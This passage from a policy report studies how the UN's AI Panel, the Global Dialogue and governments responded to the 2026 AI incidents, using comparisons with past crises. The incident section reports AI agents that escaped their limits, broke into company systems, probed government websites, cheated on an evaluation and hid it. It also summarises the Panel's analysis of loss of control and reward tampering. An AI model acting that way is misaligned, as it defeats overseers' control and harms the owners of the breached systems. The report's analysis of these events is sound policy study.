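Single cases are easy to remember selectively, so the few studies that compare many organisations are useful. In *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, Debre and Dijkstra (2021) examined how 75 of the most politically important international organisations reacted between March and June 2020. They used each organisation's website to score its response from 0 (nothing) to 5 (both new tasks and new instruments), then ran a regression suited to ranked outcomes to test which features went with higher scores.

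Of the 75 organisations, 22 did nothing or only issued statements, 35 carried on with the tools they had, and 18 took on new tasks or created new instruments. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for instance, began providing humanitarian aid. The World Trade Organization offered little beyond updated statistics, even though trade was collapsing.

Of the features of institutional design, staff size best predicted the response. An organisation with ten times as many staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond at all. Overall measures of formal authority, such as majority voting or powers delegated to a secretariat, were not significant predictors, though there was weak evidence that a right to put proposals on the agenda helped. Organisations with a broad remit expanded more often than specialised ones.

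Having both the United States and China as members made no significant difference. In a post on the LSE COVID-19 blog, the two researchers concluded that the geopolitical argument was overrated. They are more careful in their article, where they call the measure crude and note that the governing bodies of many organisations were meeting too rarely for either country to block anything. The Security Council did not act on the pandemic until 1 July.

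The study is useful here mainly for its warning about staff, because the Panel has a narrow subject and borrows its officials from other UN offices. It is weaker evidence about whether governments give organisations more power, because an organisation could score highly by launching a fund or programme on its own initiative. Large secretariats also have more people to update websites, so the method may overstate how much they did. The study does not claim to measure whether any response worked.

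Kreuder-Sonnen studied the rarer case of an organisation that exceeds its legal limits during an emergency and justifies this by necessity. His article compares the Security Council after the 11 September attacks, the WHO during SARS, and the European institutions that imposed spending cuts on indebted euro countries after 2010. In all three cases, much of the new authority became permanent. The Council, for example, has imposed general laws on all states several times since 2001, despite early objections from countries such as Brazil, India and Pakistan. He argues that organisations exceed their limits in this way only with at least the silent consent of their most powerful members, because those members can cut off money or attack the decision.

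He chose the three cases to show that the phenomenon exists in very different settings, and says they cannot show when it occurs. His later book, *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, adds cases in which states took the power back. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, a summary of the book, he argues that whether new powers last depends on what each side can persuade others to believe. They tend to last if the crisis still feels serious and the measures seem to work, and are vulnerable if they violate widely accepted individual rights. Under pressure from European courts, the Council scaled back its blacklisting of terrorism suspects, who at first had no way to appeal, but its orders to governments survived.

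By that reasoning, a duty on states to report AI incidents would be easier to keep than a power to seize a researcher's files. But the theory explains past cases better than it forecasts new ones, because whether a crisis "still feels serious" is easier to judge once the outcome is known.

A crisis can end a weak body as well as strengthen it, and the Panel is young, small and lightly funded. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's "Death of International Organizations" (2020) counted 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that more than a third had died, often after a war or another outside shock. Others survive but achieve little. Julia Gray's "Life, Death, or Zombie?" (2018) classified only about half of international economic organisations as fully alive and nearly four in ten as "zombies", which kept meeting but made little progress towards their goals. The Military Staff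 Committee would fit that description well. Debre and Dijkstra note that Gray, a political scientist, also found good staff to be critical to whether an organisation stays active.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these five responses with the four in which governments strengthened an existing body. "Backing" means support for acting through that body.

| Shock and existing body | What followed | Backing from the states that mattered | Text ready | Staff | Who had to agree |
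|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950: Military Staff Committee | Bypass; American command | No; Soviet Union and the West divided | Partly agreed principles | Military officers of five states | Five states, each with a veto |
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967: shipping organisation | Strengthened; treaties in 32 months | Yes | No | Small | A wide group of maritime states |
| Oil embargo, 1973: OECD | New agency inside the OECD in 13 months | No; United States wanted a new agency | Plan for Europe only | Experienced economists | 24 states, each with a veto |
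| Chernobyl, 1986: nuclear agency | Strengthened; treaties in 5 months | Yes, including the Soviet Union | Yes | Large | Most states |
| 11 September 2001: money-laundering task force | Strengthened in 49 days | Yes | Partly | Small | 31 members |
| SARS, 2003: WHO | Strengthened in about 2 years | Yes, mostly; China objected during the outbreak | Revision under way since 1995 | Large | Nearly all states |
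| Financial crisis, 2008: Financial Stability Forum | Modestly strengthened in 199 days | Yes | Partly | Small | G7, then G20 |
| Financial crisis, 2008: UN | Bypass through the G20 | No | Experts' proposals, after the G20 had met | Large, with little say over finance | 192 states |
| COVID-19, 2020: WHO | Few new powers; agreement unfinished | Divided; United States withdrew | No | Large | Nearly all states |

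Only the first condition, backing by the states that mattered, separates every clear success from every bypass. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the easiest way to tell whether governments backed a body is to see whether they used it. A stricter test would look for support before the shock. The Soviet Union helped draft the nuclear guidelines in 1984, and Britain and the United States had long invested in the money-laundering task force, so both cases pass. But governments had also been negotiating to expand the OECD plan before the oil embargo, which would have looked promising, and they still went elsewhere.

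The contrast between the nuclear and shipping treaties suggests that having a text ready mostly affected how quickly governments acted. The 1947 principles were also ready, but they left out the one thing the permanent members disagreed about, so they were no help in 1950.

Staff helped a body take part but did not stop governments from going around it. The OECD had some of the best economists in the world, but governments made the decision at a conference in Washington instead. A small membership sped up agreement when all the members wanted the same result, as in 2001, but slowed it when any member could block a decision. The General Assembly has a large membership and no vetoes, so it could strengthen the Panel over a major power's objections, although the other cases suggest that this might have little practical effect.

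These nine cases are a poor sample of shocks because historians write about treaties and new agencies, and advocates remember the ones that worked. Crises after which governments did nothing are easier to overlook. In June 2017, for instance, UN talks among government experts on rules for cyberspace collapsed, and days later the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine through companies around the world. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion, but no international body gained any authority over such attacks. The following year the UN General Assembly created two rival groups to continue the discussion, one backed by Russia and one by the United States.

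Kreuder-Sonnen likewise points out that many cross-border crises in recent decades could have led international organisations to intervene forcefully but did not. The COVID-19 study comes closest to a fair sample, because the researchers fixed their list of organisations before looking at the results. Only 18 of the 75 expanded what they did during the worst pandemic in a century, and the study counted expansions that involved no new legal powers. The share would be higher if it left out organisations with no reason to react, such as the whaling commission. Nobody seems to have counted how often governments formally gave these bodies new powers, but that share would be lower.

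## How did the Panel and the Dialogue respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

The Panel published an assessment of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident on 21 September 2026, 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The Dialogue had met in Geneva shortly before the disclosure, and its next meeting is in May 2027. Governments that wanted to act mostly formed new groups, and none of the joint statements they issued up to late November gave the Panel or the Dialogue any new power.

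### From the July disclosures to December

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits set for them and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused it, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic, a rival AI company, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The reported damage was to computer systems and was small compared with that of an oil embargo or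 a reactor fire.

Governments had left the Dialogue in Geneva days before Hugging Face's announcement, and some of the agents' misbehaviour was already under way while they met. Even if OpenAI had understood what was happening, no rule would have required it to tell them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | The Panel issues its preliminary report |
| Early July | Governments meet in Geneva for the first Dialogue |
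| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face incident |
| 8 September | The Dialogue's co-chairs release their summary of the Geneva meeting |
| 21 September | The Panel publishes its first thematic brief; 22 leaders issue the Call for Control |
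| 23–25 September | The Security Council discusses AI; the United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents |
| 29 September | Six US technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |
| 13 October | About 400 scientists ask for an international body |
| Late October | Leaders from 31 countries meet online about the Call for Control |
| 9 November | France announces the Paris call, which governments and AI companies sign together |
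| 22 November | The Panel releases its second brief, on building AI capacity |
| 23 November | The UN and Barbados hold a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown |
| 24 November | An Assembly committee approves Russia's draft on support for both bodies |
| December | The full Assembly is due to vote on that draft and normally settles the next year's budget; Guterres leaves office on the 31st |

### What the Panel concluded

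The Panel had no access to OpenAI's systems or staff records, so it relied on what the two companies, METR and other researchers had published. METR released the main independent account only 26 days before the brief came out, so the Panel wrote quickly.

In the press release for its brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition does not require a system to have escaped permanently. OpenAI stopped its agents, but the Panel warned against taking much comfort from that, because stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

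Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: a goal at odds with what people intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, a real system had now met all three conditions. If each is necessary, removing any one should prevent loss of control. The third is the simplest to remove, by isolating agents better during testing. But the Panel found that greater capability can help a badly aligned system find loopholes and conceal its actions, so isolation that works on current systems may not work on the next generation.

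The Panel offered two explanations of what went wrong. The first, which it called the default interpretation, is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are improving more slowly than the systems they guard. The second is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did so. The brief connects this to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring.

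Governments need to know how much weight to give each explanation. If poor security was the whole problem, regulators could borrow rules from industries that already keep dangerous things contained. If training produces the goals, agents that understand their safeguards well enough could plan around them, and regulators would have to examine how companies train their models. The Panel was more concerned about the second explanation, but it did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety.

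The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed approaches used in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but did not recommend any of them. These approaches include incident reporting, scrutiny by independent experts, and several layers of safeguards so that one failure does not cause a disaster. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, said that governments were "not starting from zero" but that these practices might not be enough for more capable agents.

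The restraint follows from the Panel's mandate to inform policy without prescribing it. It is a drawback in an emergency, when a minister is likely to ask which option to adopt first. A government with its own AI institute can work that out, but the governments the Panel could otherwise help most, those without an institute, would have a list of options and little help in choosing among them.

The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", a UN label for a text released before final editing. It promised to post updates at the same address and keep earlier versions available. This was sensible because relevant facts were still emerging within days of the brief's release. The Associated Press reported that by 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

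The Panel's second brief, released two months later, turned to capacity-building. According to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN), the Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. It also found that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. That finding bears on safety, but the brief is mainly the ordinary work that developing countries wanted from the Panel in 2025. The Panel released it the day before the Bridgetown summit and the first during the Assembly's busiest week, so it seems to have learned to publish when leaders are already meeting.

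### The Call for Control

On the day the first brief appeared, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal with 20 other leaders. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they referred to AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and made three requests:

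- Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and help every region obtain scientific expertise.
- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

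The last request goes well beyond what the Assembly agreed in 2025. A model's capabilities, rather than an accident, would trigger a meeting, so states could meet before anyone suffered harm. Someone with access to the models would have to measure those capabilities. The signatories did not say who would do this, which capabilities would count, or who would summon the states. When governments declined to give Guterres his Emergency Platform, they raised the same question of who decides.

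The signatories named neither the Panel nor the Dialogue, though "existing international mechanisms" could include both. Governments could quote that phrase to support strengthening them, or the rest of the sentence to support creating a new agency.

Press reports disagreed about how many countries had signed. The published list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Two are Finnish, because Prime Minister Petteri Orpo signed alongside Stubb, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Reports of 22 countries, such as dpa-AFX's, probably came from counting names.

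About half of the original signatories were European Union members. The others included Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so the group extended beyond the West. A day after the launch, 21 countries and the Commission had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Nine more soon joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues (*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China had signed when Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, reported on the initiative in late October.

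Støre and Stubb ran the follow-up themselves. In late October they held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries, after which experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul. Wong used the meeting to suggest a more limited step, a pilot scheme in which interested countries could securely share information on AI failures, including near misses. They could expand it once they had learned what worked. He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes.

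Wong's idea is probably the easiest of these proposals to carry out because it needs no treaty or Assembly vote. A dozen willing governments could start it and share the results with the Panel. But if they ran it only among themselves, the most useful new source of information on AI accidents would develop outside the UN's scientific body.

### Scientists, companies and the Paris call

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems with hacking abilities. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the signatories included Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* reported 420 signatories.

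The scientists proposed a body that would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public. Until that body exists, they wanted developers to adopt strict containment and to keep frontier models under independent oversight and, at first, cut off from outside networks. Two weeks earlier, six companies had signed the White House accord, which has no formal means of enforcement. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

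Bengio signed the letter as an individual, so he could ask for a new institution, which the Panel he co-chairs is not allowed to recommend. LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. That is close to the first of the Panel's two explanations, so part of the dispute among scientists is about how much the second one adds. Policymakers also disagreed about whether anything new was necessary. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

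France took another route with President Emmanuel Macron's Paris call of 9 November, which brought governments and companies into one declaration. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed at that point. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not.

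Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the companies' non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, though the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The directory could partly make up for the Panel's lack of access, since it would give members more to assess than companies' accounts of their own accidents.

Macron also wanted to make market access conditional on agreeing to the Paris principles. If large economies did that, companies would have a commercial reason to comply, somewhat as banks had when the money-laundering task force listed uncooperative countries. The UN bodies cannot apply this kind of pressure. Britain planned to make AI a leading priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would give governments another place to settle the matter without the Assembly.

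### Guterres and the Bridgetown summit

Two months after noting the Call's request for a new institution, Guterres made his own proposal. At the close of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, he asked member states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

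The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to apply these measures, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and described it as neither a treaty nor regulation.

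This is much less than the Call's signatories had asked for. No state would have to open a laboratory, and the text does not specify who would carry out the "oversight". Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding, and found no evidence of American or Chinese commitments. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Guterres hoped for initial pledges of about $3 billion to a fund for building AI capacity, but the declaration named no donors.

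Finland's minister Lulu Ranne nevertheless said the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told reporters that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

By the time of Bridgetown, governments, scientists and companies had produced four overlapping proposals.

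| Proposal | Backers | Incidents | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution |
| Scientists' letter | About 400 scientists | Registry, eventually public | New body to set containment standards |
| Paris call | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Companies give early warnings and shut down failing systems | Public directory of test results; no penalties |
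| Bridgetown framework | Guterres and Barbados; no published list of states | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | Independent oversight by an unnamed body |

All four include some kind of incident reporting or warning, which suggests this is the most likely point of agreement. They differ much more on who would receive the reports.

### What did the Panel's existence make possible?

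The clearest gain from already having a Panel was time. If the Assembly had started from nothing on 16 July and chosen members at the pace of the first selection, it would have appointed them on 3 December, more than ten weeks after the real Panel published its brief. World leaders would have met in September with company statements and a report by an American non-profit, but without an assessment from a body that most of their governments had voted to appoint.

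That gain was mostly in authority. The companies' disclosures and METR's investigation were already public, and the Panel does not claim to have found new facts about the break-in. It combined these sources with other research for governments that lack the staff to do this themselves. This is useful, particularly to small states, though it is hard to find a decision that changed because of it.

The Call could not have been a response to the brief, since both came out on the same day. Wong's comparison with aviation matches one in the brief, but people who work on AI safety had used it for years. Governments had also raised incident reporting before the shock. According to an automatic UN transcript, apparently of the Geneva meeting, Costa Rica's delegate asked for progress on compatible incident reporting, shared terminology and comparable risk categories before the 2027 Dialogue. The incident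 seems to have given more governments a reason to support an idea already in circulation, much as one would expect from Kingdon's account of policy windows.

Guterres made more use of the Panel than governments did. In Bridgetown, he pointed to its second brief, and its members were due to attend the summit. The first brief gives some support to the modest version of the crisis argument, but no government appears to have asked the Panel to assess an incident by late November.

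### What did the Dialogue do before its next meeting?

The Dialogue's known work after July consisted of its co-chairs' summary and the choice of new co-chairs for 2027, neither of which was a response to the incidents. The New York meeting is 291 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and nobody can convene the Dialogue sooner.

So the UN held its emergency discussion at the Bridgetown summit, which Guterres co-hosted and Gill, who coordinates the Panel's staff, helped organise. The summit took up questions that belong to the Dialogue, such as safety testing and the gap in capacity between rich and poor countries, and like the Dialogue it excluded military AI. If the Secretary-General can arrange a special summit with a willing host, a government could fairly ask why the Dialogue is needed in an emergency.

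A better argument for the Dialogue is its broad participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion of AI, whereas Gill's office expected about 150 participants in Bridgetown, including company leaders and scientists. Officials who met in Geneva may have found it easier to contact one another in the autumn, but nobody has documented this, and the states that led the Call had diplomatic ties long before 2026.

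The new co-chairs could use Costa Rica's list as the agenda for their consultations before May. If the consultations led to common understandings of what counts as a serious incident and how to describe one, the Dialogue would have produced something that none of the autumn's initiatives has yet.

### Did any power, mandate or budget change?

None of the autumn's declarations could amend the 2025 resolution, and the announcements of the Call, the Paris call and the Bridgetown summit give neither body new powers. In late November the full Assembly had not yet voted on Russia's draft on support for the functioning of the two bodies.

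The 130 days between Hugging Face's disclosure and 23 November are too few to conclude that governments have bypassed the Panel. In most of the earlier cases, governments took longer than that to strengthen an existing body.

The incident may also have been too small to count as a full AI shock. It led more than 30 governments to sign an appeal to "explore" an institution, although the UN's own advisers had found little interest in a strong agency two years earlier. But signing the appeal commits a government to very little, and the Call's backers do not include the governments that host most of the leading laboratories. One modest incident that has not yet led to stronger bodies should only slightly lower the estimate of *q*, the chance that governments would strengthen these bodies after a shock.

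The deadline Guterres set in Bridgetown falls around November 2027, about two months into the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact. Governments could therefore discuss the framework and the oversight it requires together with the future of the Panel and the Dialogue. Whether they do may depend on Guterres's successor, who is not obliged to keep the deadline.

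## Would the major powers let the United Nations take the lead?

The United States cannot stop the General Assembly from giving the Panel new tasks, because no state has a veto there. But it could make those tasks nearly worthless by denying the Panel access to American AI companies' records, and China could do the same with its own companies. A stronger UN body would therefore need active help from both countries, and their conduct since August 2025 gives some idea of how likely that is.

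### Three votes in fifteen months

The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the voting record of the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA), *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 79. UNO GV* (2025). The United States had reservations but did not force a vote. At the same meeting, it did force a vote on a text about routine cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. That text passed by 114 to 1, with only the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The US government evidently chose to let the AI bodies through, perhaps because they were so weak.

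The US government opposed the Panel when the General Assembly appointed its members on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also argued that AI would determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

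A second objection concerned who might influence the Panel. AP reported that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might sway. The United States also complained that the UN's process for choosing members was opaque. Two of the 40 members were American and two were Chinese. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on the list of members because it included a Russian expert who, Ukraine said, had close ties to Russian state institutions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did China and Russia.

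Nine months later that coalition split. On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee, in which every member state has a seat, approved Russia's draft resolution supporting the two bodies. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is the better one to use. According to 72news.ru, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the text with Russia, and Brazil, China and India voted for it.

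The opponents gave different reasons:

- The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also objected that the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, presumably the high-level review, before governments had discussed the substance.
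- The United Kingdom pointed out that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

Some states that did not oppose the draft were uneasy too. Mexico voted for it but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the 2027 Dialogue.

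Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, blamed Western governments for trying to delay important decisions. According to CNews, he told reporters that the text was depoliticised and stressed the need to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI. The word "depoliticised" conflicts with the headline of a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

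The 57 governments that voted against Russia's draft did not necessarily oppose the Panel. Norway, which had helped to launch the Call for Control, voted no. Australia and Canada, which had signed the Call, also objected to the draft. These governments wanted more international control of AI than the Assembly had agreed, but they did not want Russia to write the terms. Wider division in the committee also played a part. It held recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved, including one on sand and dust storms.

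The choice of sponsor would matter in any attempt to strengthen the Panel after a crisis. Costa Rica and Spain spent seven months finding a text that no country would vote against. A government in a hurry would have to skip much of that work, and a draft from Russia, China or the United States could lose dozens of votes because of who proposed it.

The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December. It usually confirms what its committees approve, because the same states vote in both. Adoption would change little, since the published summaries of the draft's 13 paragraphs mention no new power or money for the Panel or the Dialogue.

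### What the powers told the Security Council

France called a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September 2026, two days after the Panel published its first thematic brief. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", The Indian Express reported. The 2025 resolution gives the Panel no right to address the Council, so his invitation to speak modestly raised the Panel's standing.

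The United States was the clearest opponent of a larger UN role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that the Council and similar bodies should share best practices and help countries build expertise at home, instead of setting up a "global regulatory scheme". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He did want American oversight, and promised to watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice, Arab News reported.

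China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also warned against countries "banding together" in exclusive technology groups, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models, which are China's speciality. He was partly promoting Chinese technology, and the incident had helped his case. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the same meeting that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

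China risks little by supporting the UN while the United States blocks anything stronger. Fu's reported remarks included no offer to let foreign experts examine Chinese models. When China welcomed the Panel's appointment in February, it asked for capacity-building to be a "core issue", which would steer the Panel towards development and away from inspections. If the US government ever agreed to international inspectors, China would have to decide whether to admit them too, and it has resisted outside investigators during disease outbreaks.

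Britain and France both wanted international rules, but neither proposed giving the job to the Panel, at least in press accounts of their speeches. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom, which governments also had to regulate to gain the benefits and avoid the worst. France's follow-up, the Paris call, also bypassed the UN.

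Russia, which also has a veto in the Council, excluded military uses of AI from its November draft. In 2025 it argued that other UN forums already dealt with autonomous weapons. That argument looks weaker now that states have put off the UN's discussion of regulating AI weapons until 2028, as 72news.ru reported. Russia's ambassador has also said that he sees no need for further limits on military AI. An accident involving an army's AI system could therefore be outside the Panel's remit and happen while the weapons forum is not discussing rules.

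American companies asked the Council for much more than their own government did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification methods, and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Either company could send the Panel its incident reports now, which would be an easy way to show that it meant what it said. A public promise to do so would also be harder to withdraw during a crisis than a private one.

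### The venues that could take the UN's place

A government that wanted to act quickly after a shock would have at least six other places to go.

| Venue | Who belongs | What it could do within days |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Warn the other government privately |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the EU takes part | Hold a leaders' call and issue a joint statement |
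| G20, led by Britain in 2027 | 19 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, with the EU and the African Union | Arrange a leaders' video meeting, probably within a few weeks |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A Chinese initiative that invites all states | Coordinate Chinese technical help |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, without China | Compare test results and technical findings |
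| White House accord | The US government and six American technology companies | Bring the companies' chief executives together and press them for information |

**The US–China channel** would probably be the fastest if both governments used it. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September 2026, their officials discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News. The US government announced the channel the day after the meeting, along with a regular dialogue on AI. China already accepted the principle, as Xi had said at the meeting that both countries were responsible for keeping the technology under human control.

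The threshold could cause trouble, because each government would decide for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have qualified in July, when even OpenAI took days to realise that its agents were responsible. A government might also refuse to answer the other's call. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Other countries would learn only what the two governments decided to tell them.

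**The G7** can act within hours when its members agree. Its leaders held a video call on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In 2023 the group also agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI models. But the United States is due to lead the group in 2027, and its president could either organise a joint response quickly or keep one off the agenda to protect an American company.

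**The G20** has the broader membership but is slower. Its leaders met by video on COVID-19 on 26 March 2020, 15 days after the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, and could only promise to cooperate. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, so it will control the agenda and have a year of meetings in which to prepare a response. But the G20 works by consensus, so the US objection that Kratsios made in the Security Council would count just as much there, and Russia could object too.

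China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters, but it has not treated the organisation as a replacement for the UN. In its "Xiong'an Vision" for global governance, published in October 2026, China put the UN at the centre of AI rules and promised developing countries more open-source cooperation (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). If an American system caused the next shock, a Chinese-led organisation could offer affected countries engineers and models while the Assembly debated, but it could tell them little about why the American system had failed.

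The network of safety institutes has the technical skill that the political forums lack. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American institutes have tested models before release under agreements with companies, so they might be able to examine a failed system within days. No institute has to share its findings with the others, and a company's lawyers may restrict what it can pass on. Still, the network fits the US position well, because Kratsios said he wanted technical bodies that share methods and build expertise at home. The Panel could get some of the institutes' findings by consulting their experts, without asking the US government to accept UN authority.

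The White House accord of 29 September gives the US government a direct channel to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported, but the accord is voluntary and no foreign government is a party. In the first days of a crisis involving one of the six, the White House would probably learn more than anyone else outside the company, and it would then decide how much to share.

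Most governments would be outside the fastest and best-informed of these venues. Mills cites a finding by the UN's advisory body that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives. If a foreign AI system caused hospitals in one of those countries to stop working, a Panel briefing might be the health minister's only account of the failure that did not come from the company behind the system or its government. The two bodies could provide such accounts even if the major powers made all the important decisions elsewhere.

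### Would a worse shock change the American position?

The US government has changed its position on the UN's role in AI before. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and later that year the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. An election reversed that policy without any crisis. But some American objections predate the current administration. When the Council first discussed AI in 2023, the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. A future president might rejoin the UN's AI work and still refuse to let states such as China and Russia oversee American laboratories.

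Shocks have changed American policy towards the UN before. President George W. Bush's administration had little enthusiasm for new international commitments in 2001, but after the September 11 attacks it drafted the Security Council's binding resolution on terrorist financing. This is the best precedent for thinking that an AI incident much worse than any so far could persuade the United States to support a larger UN role in AI.

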